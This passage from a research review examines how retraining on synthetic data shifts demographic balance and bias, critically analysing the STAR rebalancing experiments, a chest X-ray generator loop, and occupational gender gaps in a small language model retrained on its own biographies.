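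| Dataset | Groups and labels in the images with generator-side STAR | Resulting classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Better balanced, though the favourable label still became too common | Fairer than with classifier-side STAR, but less accurate |
| Coloured SVHN | More red digits; the favourable label stayed near its original 60% | Less fair than with classifier-side STAR |
| CelebA | More men and more "attractive" labels, but still far from equal | Fairer than with classifier-side STAR, but less accurate |
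| FairFace | Large racial disparities remained | About as unfair as without STAR |

The fairness gains on CelebA are hard to interpret, because the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance.

Coloured SVHN shows that better group shares need not produce a fairer classifier. STAR brought the four categories closer to balance in the images, but the classifiers still mostly gave green digits the favourable label and red digits the unfavourable one. STAR's dependence on the previous classifier's labels may have contributed. If that classifier labelled digits purely by colour, every green digit in the pool would be labelled favourable and every red digit unfavourable. STAR could then fill only half the batch by quota, and the random examples filling the rest would come from the same two categories. The next classifier would learn the colour rule again, even if the images included every combination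 of colour and digit.

### Results with half real data

Wyllie and colleagues also ran STAR on coloured MNIST with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. As in their other loops that used half real data, each classifier's predictions set the quotas for the next sample of real digits.

In the label loop, the real data already prevented most of the damage. Classifier-side STAR made the classifiers somewhat fairer, but helped far less than in the fully synthetic loop. The fairness differences settled at higher values around generation 25. Wyllie and colleagues explain that STAR acts through the labels one classifier passes to the next, so rebalancing those labels has less effect when half the data do not depend on them.

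When the generators were also retrained, the ranking of the two versions reversed. Classifier-side STAR gave substantially better accuracy and fairness, although additional false negatives widened the accuracy gap between groups. It did better because it made the classifiers' predictions more balanced, so the next real sample, from which the generators learned, was more balanced too. With generator-side STAR, the first generators were still biased and produced unfair classifiers. Their predictions then led to a skewed real sample, which protected only the most common categories from collapse.

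The advantage of classifier-side STAR depends on this sampling rule and might disappear if a developer drew the real examples at random. These runs also covered only coloured digits, so they don't show which version would work better for faces.

### Why selection could not restore FairFace's missing groups

FairFace has 28 categories, formed from seven races, two age groups and two sexes. With a batch of 256, each quota is about nine faces, and a 25% budget produces a pool of 320. A category that makes up 0.5% of the generated faces will have only one or two faces in the pool on average. A developer could keep drawing until the quota was full, but a category with a 0.1% share would need about 9,000 draws for a single batch, and more draws wouldn't help if the generator had stopped producing the category.

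The original dataset was racially balanced, but the generators produced too few usable faces from the smaller intersectional categories, especially categories of non-white people. Wyllie and colleagues infer that algorithmic reparation should begin when developers collect data, and that balanced quotas may not be enough. STAR can also draw its pool from the original data, which could restore a missing category if real examples of it exist.

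The race classifier caused a different problem, because faces it misclassified could count toward the wrong group's quota. Suppose 80% of the generated faces are white, the other six groups share the rest equally, and the classifier spreads its mistakes evenly across groups. The classifier was about 80% accurate for white faces and 45% accurate for the others, so only about a quarter of the faces it identified as Indian would be Indian, and almost half would be white. STAR would count all of them toward the Indian quota, making the training batch look more diverse than it was.

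Label errors can cause a similar problem in CelebA. If the annotator is wrong about 18% of faces in every category, then out of 1,000 faces it will correctly label 96 men as attractive and mistakenly label 54 other men as attractive. About 36% of the men labelled attractive are therefore mislabelled, compared with 9% of the women. The rate is higher for men because far more men than women have "unattractive" as their original label. STAR takes as many examples as it can from small categories, so it also takes a larger share of these errors.

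Wyllie and colleagues are also concerned that if STAR selects examples of a small group more often than others, classifiers will have more chances to mislabel them. Generators would also reproduce that part of the data more heavily, which may make it collapse sooner. The experiments don't measure this effect separately from the others, so it is only a plausible explanation for some of the poor results.

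### Who sets the quotas

Wyllie and colleagues used equal quotas because they are not experts in algorithmic reparation and did not study a particular application. They warn that no distribution is a neutral standard for the best mix of people for a task. For the same reason, they describe their results as changes in fairness and do not claim to have achieved equity or justice.

Equal quotas come close to classification parity, which Davis and colleagues criticise. If every group has the same number of favourable and unfavourable labels, the batch satisfies demographic parity, which is a form of classification parity. STAR does allocate training examples unequally, because it selects rare categories more often than common ones, but it responds only to scarcity, not to past harm. In CelebA, it therefore increases the share of men, who are not a historically marginalised group. A reparative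 target might differ from both the original shares and equal shares, and someone would have to justify it in each case.

*Algorithmic Reparation* suggests two ways to involve more people in such decisions. One is to bring in archivists and museum curators, whose professions have long dealt with consent, inclusion and privacy in their collections. They could also help decide which data not to collect. Wyllie and colleagues support this and add that archival methods could record where data came from, which would help developers identify synthetic examples before training on them. The other is to design systems with the communities they affect. For example, Data for Black Lives has reportedly trained former prisoners in data science so that they can take part in reforming criminal justice.

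Communities involved in the process could also challenge the categories themselves. STAR needs a fixed list of groups, and Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that racial classifications vary between places and may not reflect differences in skin tone. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveyed 58 critical works on fair machine learning and found recurring concerns about racial classification and the lack of democratic deliberation. Another recurring theme was "predatory inclusion", in which a group can be better represented in a system and still be worse off for it, as when more accurate facial recognition makes people easier to track.

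A balanced batch is therefore weak evidence of a just outcome. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) argues that the ultimate test of an algorithm is its impact in practice, and no one outside the laboratory used the models that Wyllie and colleagues trained. For CelebA, reviewers taking a reparative approach might start by asking why anyone needs a model to judge which faces are attractive. If there were no good answer, Davis and colleagues' approach would favour withdrawing the classifier over balancing its training data.

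## Chest X-rays: the disappearance of women and of the young and old

Medical images are often private and scarce, so synthetic ones could plausibly end up in a training loop. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on chest X-rays and tracked the apparent sex and age of the people in them. Over four generations, the male share rose from 53% to 70%, and the ages narrowed to around 60. The researchers write that this effectively erased women, although 31% of the final images still counted as female. They don't explain how they decided the sex or age of an X-ray that belongs to no real patient, so it is also uncertain how much the images themselves changed.

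### The generator and the loop

The experiment began with 5,534 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. He et al. shrank them to greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels and trained a diffusion model on them. The model was unconditional, so it took no text prompt or other instructions. Users could not request an X-ray of an 80-year-old woman, only another image like those in the training data.

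Each later model trained with the same settings on 5,534 images from the model before it and no real data, so this was a full-replacement loop. The paper uses "Generation 0" for both the real X-rays and the first model, so it isn't clear whether the generation 1 images came from a model trained on real or synthetic X-rays. The four generations may therefore include only three rounds of training on synthetic data.

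### Changes in sex, age and disease

Image quality fell steadily. He and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features that an image-recognition network extracts. Identical sets score zero. The four generations scored 22.9, 51.3, 78.8 and 115.9 against the real X-rays. The later images had less contrast between tissues and less distinct anatomical boundaries.

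The male share rose from 53.2% to 69.5%, or 16.3 percentage points. Sampling noise can't explain a change that large, because its standard deviation over four generations of 5,534 images each is only about 1.3 points. If the generators caused the change, their effect in each generation must have been fairly large. In the log-odds model of sharpening, the factor *k* would have to be about 1.6 in every generation. If unequal fitting was the cause, each generator would have to lose about 16% of the women relative to the men.

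He and colleagues appear to have run this chain only once, so their result isn't enough to distinguish between the two mechanisms. Women were the slightly smaller group in these X-rays, as men were in the celebrity faces that Wyllie and colleagues used, and the smaller group shrank in both cases. That fits sharpening, but with only two chains, the match could easily be due to chance.

The change in age was more extreme. The real patients had a mean age of 64.6, with a standard deviation of 17.3 years and a range from 18 to 100. He and colleagues measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of years by which people's ages would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. By generation 4, it was 10.3 years. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, the standard deviation must have shrunk to about five years, which would put nearly everyone between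 50 and 70. On these figures, young adults and very old people had almost disappeared, while women were still common.

The researchers tracked diseases with a classifier that others had trained on MIMIC-CXR. The three findings that appeared in more than half of the real images remained fairly stable: an enlarged heart (64.8%), fluid around the lungs (58.0%) and atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung (54.3%). Pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, declined markedly by generation 4. Lung opacity, a general term for cloudy areas, became increasingly rare.

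Sharpening would produce this pattern. However, atelectasis normally appears on an X-ray as an opacity, so it is odd that one remained common while the other became rare. The classifier may have been less reliable on the later images. The abstract also lists fluid around the lungs among the findings that vanish from synthetic content, but it did not vanish from the images.

### Whether the images changed or only the readings

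The paper names the classifier that detected diseases, but it doesn't name one for sex or age or give error rates for either. Since the generator took no prompts, its images had no intended sex or age, so a model almost certainly had to predict both. The figures for the real X-rays appear to come from hospital records. If so, the experiment compares recorded sex and age for the real X-rays with predicted sex and age for the synthetic ones.

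If the true male share had stayed at 53.2% and the classifier recognised every man, it would have had to mistake about 35% of the women for men to arrive at 69.5%, according to the formula for attribute-classifier error. A good classifier makes far fewer mistakes on clear X-rays. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), which introduces the newer X-ray generator RoentGen-v2, used a sex classifier that was right on about 97% of real images. But the fourth-generation images were far from clear. One of the main signs of sex in a chest X-ray is the shadow of breast tissue, which is often faint, so a loss of contrast could lead a classifier to mistake many women for men.

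Age is even easier to misread in this way. A model trained to predict age with the smallest possible error will predict close to the average when an image contains little information about age, so blurred X-rays would all seem to show middle-aged people. Suppose patients' true ages have a standard deviation of 17.3 years. If the model's typical error is 7 years, its estimates will have a standard deviation of about 16 years. If blurring raises the error to 16 years, that standard deviation will fall below 7, although the patients' true ages vary as much as before.

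He and colleagues offer little evidence against this explanation. They tested whether the change in the sex ratio was statistically significant, but this only rules out chance, and a classifier that consistently mistook women for men could also produce a significant change. The doctors in the study reviewed written discharge summaries, not X-rays. A useful control would degrade real X-rays of known patients until they resembled the later generations, then count how often the same classifiers changed their answers.

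RoentGen-v2 shows that classifiers can identify sex and age from good synthetic X-rays. It takes prompts that specify sex, race and age, and its developers kept an image only if the classifiers' predictions matched the prompt. They retried prompts whose images failed this check, and eventually discarded none because of sex and only 0.2% because of age. Classification errors are therefore less likely to have distorted the results for He and colleagues' early generations than for their last ones. Most likely, the images really did shift towards men, and classification errors exaggerated the shift by an unknown amount.

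### Real data, more synthetic data and filtering

He and colleagues tried three remedies: replacing part of each training set with real X-rays, increasing the number of synthetic images, and filtering out poor synthetic images before adding real ones. They report demographic results for only the first two. The table gives the results at generation 4.

| Training data in each generation | Male share | Distance from real ages |
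|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays, for comparison | 53.2% | 0 |
| Synthetic only, 5,534 images | 69.5% | 10.30 years |
| 25% real | Further from 53.2% than with half real data | 10.46 years |
| 50% real | 52.6% | 8.63 years |
| 75% real | Further from 53.2% than with half real data | 7.64 years |
| Synthetic only, 500 images | 74.2% | 9.19 years |
| Synthetic only, growing from 1,000 to 2,500 images | 74.2% | 9.99 years |
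| 25% real, with quality filtering | Not reported | Not reported |

Training on half real data restored the balance of the sexes almost exactly, which is better than the simple models of sharpening and unequal fitting predict. If the push towards men had been as strong as in the synthetic-only loop, the male share would have been between 56% and 61%. Real data may have weakened the push by improving the images, or the clearer images may have been easier to classify. Surprisingly, 75% real data did worse than 50%. Differences between individual runs may explain this, in which case the figure of 52.6% is partly due to chance.

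Adding real data barely changed the ages. A training set that was a quarter real made no useful difference, and even one that was three-quarters real reduced the distance from the real ages by only about a quarter. This makes it doubtful that the narrowing built up over generations. When 75% of a training set is real, its ages can be at most a quarter as far from the real ages as the previous generator's output was. If that output was about 7.6 years off, the training set was only about 1.9 years off. The next generator's images were again 7.6 years off, so most of the distance must have arisen in a single generation.

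Either the generator lost most young and old patients at once, even though its training data included them, or the age model classified nearly all patients in the synthetic images as middle-aged. The second explanation seems more likely, because a generator that reproduced age so badly would probably also have distorted the balance of men and women, and it did not when half the data was real. The age result is therefore much weaker evidence of drift than the sex result.

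In a small test, using more synthetic data did not lower the share of men, as we would expect if sharpening or unequal fitting caused the change. One loop used 500 images per generation and the other grew to 2,500, but both ended with 74.2% men. Their FID scores were about 192 and 172. The main loop, with 5,534 images, ended with a smaller share of men and better images, so the paper can't exclude a modest benefit from larger datasets.

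To filter the synthetic images, He and colleagues scored each one on its visual features, contrast and edges, and discarded the quarter that they judged redundant or degraded. They mixed the rest with 25% real data. This improved image quality at generation 4 by 40%, to nearly the level reached with 50% real data and no filter. They conclude in the abstract that real data and filtering together preserve diversity, but they did not report whether filtering kept women, young people or old people from disappearing from the images.

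A filter can remove a group if the generator draws its members badly or a classifier fails to recognise them. The developers of RoentGen-v2 wrote about 156,000 prompts each for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients. Judging by the number of images they kept, 37% of the prompts for Asian patients failed the checks, compared with less than 0.2% for every other group, so Asian patients made up 17% of the final dataset instead of 25%. They were also the smallest group in the generator's real training data, with 2,452 X-rays against 45,102 for white patients. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* attributes the failures to this kind of imbalance and to the lack of direct signs of race in an X-ray.

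The RoentGen-v2 experiment covered only one generation. If someone repeated the process and Asian patients' images kept failing at the same rate, their share would fall below 5% after four generations.

### Predicted effects on diagnosis

He and colleagues predict that diagnostic models trained on the fourth-generation images would work best for middle-aged men and worse for women, young adults and old people. They did not check this prediction. They trained some classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and others on 5,000 synthetic ones, tested both on 500 real X-rays, and reported accuracy for each disease but not for each sex or age group.

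The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with a disease a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Training on synthetic images lowered the AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for fractures and for fluid around the lungs. Some of these differences are uncertain. If 20 of the 500 test images showed a fracture, the standard error of a single AUROC would be roughly 0.07, so measuring it separately by sex or age would require a much larger test set.

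A second test added 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones. The extra images brought no reliable gain overall, since accuracy improved slightly for some diseases and declined for others. Again, the results do not show whether women or older patients fared worse than others.

The prediction is plausible, since chest X-ray classifiers already perform unequally across groups without repeated training on synthetic data. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes tests by Glocker and colleagues in which performance at recognising X-rays with no disease was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups. Performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. Training on data with fewer women might widen the gap for women, but the size of the effect depends on how many women the data include and whether signs of disease look different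 in women.

He and colleagues also ran training loops on clinical text, where the vocabulary of synthetic radiology reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200 in four generations. Another model wrote reports on real X-rays but was trained on reports from earlier generations, and the rate at which it falsely reported no acute problem rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. These results show a loss of medical information but don't cover demographic groups.

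### Other medical studies

*Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) reported that no research had examined long-term fairness in health care. The experiment by He and colleagues still seems to be the only medical study that follows demographic groups through several generations of synthetic training data. Other studies have compared real patients with one generation of synthetic records, and different groups gained in different datasets.

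In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, the generator produced too many female patients, the opposite of the shift in the X-rays. It also had trouble reproducing neuropsychiatric conditions in men and rare cancers in women, so correcting the overall sex ratio would not have made the records accurate for both sexes. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* found that a synthetic version of the hospital dataset MIMIC-III heavily overrepresented White and Asian patients and heavily underrepresented Black patients.

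A later generator trained on either set of records would start from shares that were already wrong, but the errors might grow, shrink or stay the same. According to *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, researchers don't yet know when synthetic data amplify an imbalance and when they reduce it.

Label loops have also begun to appear in medical research. *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* describes a model that outlines the spinal cord in scans. Its developers normally correct its failed outlines by hand before using them for training. When they skipped this step and retrained the model on its own outlines, it underestimated the cord's average cross-sectional area in healthy people on all six types of scan. They did not test for demographic bias, but such errors could create it if they were larger for one sex or age group, whose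 healthy members would then appear to have unusually thin spinal cords.

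## Occupational gender bias in a language model retrained on its own biographies

Gender bias can also pass from one language model to the next through ordinary prose. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, published in August 2026, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written. After each round they tested whether it recognised the professions of real men and women equally well. They report that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and call this "fairness collapse". Their tables give fairly good evidence that the synthetic biographies increased bias, because the gap in recognition did not widen when the model kept training on human-written biographies instead. The evidence that bias keeps growing, or that it appears before other damage, is much weaker.

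### The biographies and the training regimes

The human biographies come from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the job, so that a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text.

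The full dataset has 118,400 biographies of professors but only 1,406 of rappers. Proskurina and colleagues sampled about 990 biographies from each profession, 27,752 in all, so that no profession would disappear simply because it was rare. They did not balance men and women within professions. In the test biographies, about 91% of the nurses are women and 90% of the rappers are men.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion parameters, on the human biographies. This produced generation 0, which then wrote new biographies by one of two methods. In the first, the model continued a real biography from its opening words. The researchers considered openings of 5 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which left the model to write between 92% and 38% of the text. In the second, the prompt contained three example biographies and an instruction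 to write one for a given profession.

When the model continues a real opening, such as "She received her BS degree", the person's gender is already set. When it writes from examples instead, the model also generates the gender, so men could become rarer among the nurses in each new dataset. The results tables do not give the numbers of men and women in the generated biographies.

Proskurina and colleagues combined each writing method with two training regimes. Each generation either continued from the previous generation's weights or restarted from the same initial weights. A control model was trained repeatedly on the human biographies. Its perplexity on them, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, kept falling, so it evidently carried its weights over too.

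### How a choice between two professions yields a fairness gap

To test the model, the researchers gave it a real biography and two possible professions, one of them correct. Each profession always had the same alternative: physician for nurses, paralegal for attorneys, and teacher for professors. The model's answer was the profession to which it assigned the higher probability as a continuation of the prompt.

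The equal opportunity gap for nurses is the share of male nurses whom the model classified as "nurse" rather than "physician", minus the same share for female nurses. A positive gap means that the model classified male nurses correctly more often than female nurses, and a negative gap means the reverse.

The researchers then combined the 28 gaps into one number. They describe it in their main text as the average of the squared gaps, but in an appendix as the root mean square, which is the square root of that average. The tables use the root mean square. For generation 0, the published gaps give an average square of 173.7, and the square root of that is the reported 13.18. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) used the same summary because it gives large gaps more weight. On the same collection of biographies, its simple classifier had a gap of 17.3 points with names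 and pronouns included and 11.1 without them. That classifier had to choose among all 28 occupations, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but gaps of this size also occur outside training loops.

The gender gap depends heavily on which other occupations the model can choose. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier, which chose among all 28 occupations, recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Proskurina and colleagues compared surgeons with dentists, another mostly male profession in these data, and found a gap of only 4 points at generation 0. Associating men with "surgeon" does little to help a model recognise male surgeons when the alternative is also a typically male job. A comparison with nurses might have given a very different result.

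Recognition gaps can also change who remains in a dataset. If a recruiter kept only the surgeons that De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier recognised, the odds of finding a woman among them would be multiplied by 0.545/0.71, the ratio of the recognition rates for women and men. Women's share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, by the same arithmetic as for unequal fitting. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such steps, and the smaller gender's share kept shrinking. In Proskurina and colleagues' loop, the model's test answers never determine which biographies enter the next training set, so any feedback has to come from the text the model generates.

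### The gap over five generations

The table gives the combined gap in percentage points. Proskurina and colleagues number the control's generations from 1 to 5, but its first generation has the same results as generation 0 of the other loops, so the table shows the control's generations as 0 to 4.

| Training text and weights | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
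| Real openings, weights carried over | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Real openings, weights reset | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Examples, weights carried over | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Examples, weights reset | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human biographies only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

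The first round of training on human biographies widened the gap from 10.32 points in the original Qwen model to 13.18. Every later figure for the control, which kept training on the same biographies, is below 13.18, while every figure for a model trained on synthetic text is above it. This comparison is the best evidence in the study, and it means that something about the synthetic text probably caused the additional increase.

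It is less clear from the table whether the gap grows with each generation. With real openings and reset weights, it rose by 4.3 points in the first generation and by only 0.4 points over the next four. With examples and carried-over weights, it peaked in the second generation and then fell almost to its starting value. Only the other two loops show much growth after the first generation. A single round could account for a large part of the bias, as with the gender labels in *Data Feedback Loops*.

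Proskurina and colleagues write that carrying over the weights makes the effect stronger and more consistent. That fits the loops with real openings, where the final gap was 1.5 points larger with carried-over weights than with reset ones, but in the loops with examples it was 5.5 points smaller. They describe the gap in the carried-over loop with examples as about 16 to 18 points, but its last two values were below 14.

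In the reset loops, each generation discarded the previous generation's weights, yet both loops ended with gaps of about 18 or 19 points. The text alone was apparently enough to widen the gap, and Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that exposure to biased synthetic text is the main cause. Starting every model from the same clean base would not protect a developer if the new training text were biased.

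### Attorneys, nurses and filmmakers

In the loop with real openings and carried-over weights, attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squared gaps. If the gaps for these two professions had stayed at their generation 0 values, the combined gap would have reached 15.6 points instead of 19.4. The table follows both professions and two others through that loop.

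| Profession (alternative) | Before any biographies | Gen. 0 | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney (paralegal) | −0.1 | 20.5 | 39.9 | 37.9 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Nurse (physician) | −3.9 | −8.8 | −7.0 | −8.3 | −15.6 | −25.4 | −42.8 |
| Filmmaker (photographer) | 1.8 | −2.6 | −10.2 | −15.6 | −11.5 | −20.8 | −28.7 |
| Model (painter) | 26.7 | 6.6 | −19.0 | −20.8 | −7.3 | −21.4 | 23.6 |

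The attorney gap of 49 points means, for example, that if the final model correctly identified 95% of male attorneys, it identified only 46% of female attorneys and labelled the rest paralegals. The original Qwen model had almost no gap. Training on human biographies created one of about 20 points, and the first synthetic generation doubled it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found that their classifier labelled some male paralegals as attorneys, but identified them correctly once the researchers swapped the pronouns and removed the first names.

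For nurses, the bias was against men, whom the model increasingly misclassified as physicians. This fits the idea that the loop strengthens existing stereotypes, and the nurse gap also ended wider than it began in each of the other three loops. The worst result probably came from the text that the model added after the real openings, rather than from a loss of male nurses in the training text, because those openings would usually have preserved each person's gender.

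The stereotype explanation does not account for the filmmakers, because the language model recognised female filmmakers more often than male ones. About two-thirds of filmmakers are men, almost the same share as among photographers, so a language model that relied more heavily on gender would be unlikely to produce this result. The gender gap for people who work as models changed direction twice.

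Proskurina and colleagues write that recursive training reinforces associations already present in the human biographies rather than just adding noise, and their examples include software engineers and interior designers. But the software engineer gap went from 5.0 points in favour of women to 5.6 in favour of men, and the interior designer gap shrank from 30 points to 21 after reaching 49 in generation 4. Across all 28 professions in this loop, 14 gaps grew in their original direction between generations 0 and 5, 13 shrank or changed sides, and one stayed at zero. The gaps that grew tended to change more than the others, so the average size of the gaps still rose from 7.9 to 13.2 points.

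Squaring the gaps removes their direction, so the combined figure, a root mean square, can rise even if no stereotype has become stronger. This would happen if synthetic text only made the model's treatment of each profession more erratic.

The other loops reached quite different final gaps in the same professions:

| Profession | Gen. 0 | Openings, carried over | Openings, reset | Examples, carried over | Examples, reset |
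|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 20.5 | 49.0 | 12.4 | 0.2 | 49.7 |
| Nurse | −8.8 | −42.8 | −11.7 | −28.7 | −10.4 |
| Professor | 21.7 | 31.2 | 49.2 | 4.2 | 33.9 |
| Teacher | −0.8 | −8.7 | −4.7 | −25.4 | −1.7 |

The attorney gap of 0.2 in the third loop could mean that the model had learned to recognise female attorneys, or that it now answered "attorney" for nearly everyone. The published tables can't show which, because they give only the difference in accuracy between genders and not the accuracy for each. The combined gap returned to 13.45 in that loop, but the gaps for teachers and nurses were far larger than in the original model.

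### Whether fairness failed before general ability

The claim that fairness fails before general ability depends on how general ability is measured. Proskurina and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Their strongest evidence comes from the first generation of the reset loop with real openings. The combined gap rose from 13.18 to 17.51 points, while the MMLU score went from 42.14% to 42.16% and the share of correct professions from 80.05% to 80.16%, so a developer tracking only the last two measures would have missed the problem.

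Over more generations the order becomes less clear. In the loop with real openings and carried-over weights, the MMLU score fell to 32.08%, a decline that Proskurina and colleagues call more gradual than the rise in bias. But MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for lucky guesses by converting a score of *a* on four-option questions to genuine knowledge of (4*a* − 1)/3 of the answers. By this formula, genuine knowledge fell from 22.9% of the answers at generation 0 to 9.4% at generation 5, a loss of 59%, while the fairness gap grew by 47%. These percentages measure different things, but the first indicates that the model had lost much of its general ability.

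The control's MMLU score also fell, from 42.14% to 34.57%, even though its training included no synthetic text. It lost 1.9 points per generation, against 2.0 in the loop with real openings and carried-over weights. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from repeated training on biographies. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes MMLU as one of the most common tests for it after training on a narrow subject. The reset loops, which accumulated less training on biographies, still scored 39.14% and 37.31%.

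MMLU is a poor indicator of model collapse in this experiment because the score fell for a reason that had little to do with synthetic data. Whether bias rose before or after that drop is therefore weak evidence about how collapse develops.

Perplexity is also a poor comparison. It improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the same loop, and Proskurina and colleagues present this as evidence that bias can grow while language modelling gets better. But they measured perplexity on the text that each generation trained on. A model's own biographies are likely to become easier to predict as they become more uniform, so the loss of variety could itself improve the score. Repeated training also improves it, since the control's perplexity on the human biographies fell to 12.01.

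Studies of collapse usually measure perplexity on human text kept out of training, as Drayson and colleagues did. The same measurement on unused human biographies would have shown whether Proskurina and colleagues' model was already getting worse at predicting real ones. The paper's example gives some reason to suspect that it was. A real dietitian's biography mentions Pilates, Italian food and four children, while the model's later continuations of the same opening describe generic clinical careers and sometimes end in fragments of web pages.

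Results on two other bias tests are hard to interpret because the control has no published results on them. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of nearly identical sentences and counts how often a model assigns the stereotyped one a higher likelihood. SoFA measures how much the likelihood of stereotyped statements varies with the gender group they mention. In the loop with real openings and carried-over weights, the SoFA score doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, though part of that rise might come from repeated training. In the corresponding reset loop, the stereotyped sentence was more likely in 57.81% of CrowS-Pairs at the start, 60.00% in generation 2 and 56.25% at the end.

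One other measure does have a control, and on that measure the synthetic text had little effect. Proskurina and colleagues compared how predictable women's and men's biographies in each profession were to the model. The average difference moved from −0.093 to about −0.106 in the same carried-over loop and to −0.103 in the control. Fashion models account for roughly four-fifths of the loop's final average. For nurses, the difference hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.083, although the recognition gap grew almost fivefold.

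Bias and model collapse can probably still develop separately. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 became more politically slanted over successive training rounds even when the researchers kept model collapse under control. However, that experiment concerned bias in political news, not gender bias.

### How much could be chance

The tables give one value for each generation and no spread between repeated runs, so each loop apparently ran once. A single run is a less reliable measure of fairness than of accuracy. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same small network 50 times to predict people's incomes. Its overall performance barely varied, but the fairness difference between men and women varied widely, mostly because each run received the training examples in a different order. Predictions about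 underrepresented groups were the least stable. Proskurina and colleagues treat a jump in unfairness with little change in accuracy as an early warning, but chance can produce the same pattern.

Their tables suggest that chance had a large effect on the results. In the reset loop with real openings, the nurse gap went from −8.1 to −49.4 and back to −11.7 in successive generations. Bias stored in the weights can't explain this, because the weights were reset to the same starting point each time. The test set has about 19,600 biographies, or 700 per profession on average. A profession of that size with the same gender balance as nursing would include only 64 men, and the standard error of their recognition rate would be about 6 points, which is substantial but far too small to explain a swing of 40 points.

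In the first generation, the two loops that used examples have identical predictability figures for all 28 professions, so they evidently shared one model. The two loops with real openings did not share a model. If they too had the same starting weights and used openings of the same length, they differed only by chance. Yet their gaps were 40 and 21 points for attorneys, and −19 and 46 points for the profession of model.

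Random error in the test also inflates the combined gap. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of differences between groups are too high on average when the group figures are noisy. For the mean of squared gaps, the average squared error adds directly to the result, so it can be subtracted. With a typical error of 5 points per profession, the true combined gap would be about 12.2 instead of 13.18 at generation 0, and 18.7 instead of 19.38 at generation 5. Test error therefore explains almost none of the increase. Variation between training runs is a more serious concern.

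Repeating the loops would show how serious this problem is. Researchers seldom do this, partly because of the cost of training, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three random seeds to study cognitive biases. Even accuracy can be unreliable in a single run. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the variance across five seeds reached 18.22 on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. But some measures of bias are stable enough for three runs to be informative. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a difference of 0.38 between models fine-tuned on two datasets, with standard deviations of only 0.013 and 0.024 across seeds.

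Qwen2.5-0.5B is small enough that several repetitions should be practical. The most useful analysis would average each profession's gap over the runs, keeping its sign, before squaring it, so that random swings cancelled out and only consistent changes remained. Ganesh and colleagues also propose a check that needs less compute. They measure fairness repeatedly during one training run and use that variation to estimate the variation between runs.

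Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole difference between synthetic and human text, because the control's combined gap stayed within a range of two points and no synthetic loop ever fell to its starting value. But the 1.5-point difference between carried-over and reset weights in the loops with real openings is very weak evidence about which regime is safer, because it is smaller than three of the five changes between neighbouring generations of the reset loop.

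Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Harmon and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models forgot slightly less when trained further on code or mathematics, which is a reason to expect smaller losses on MMLU in a bigger model, but not necessarily a smaller gender gap. The training settings may also matter, since Proskurina and colleagues chose the highest of three learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. Every biography in the dataset is in English and labelled with one of two genders, so the experiment provides no evidence about race, age or other languages.

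## Language models whose users decide what data comes next

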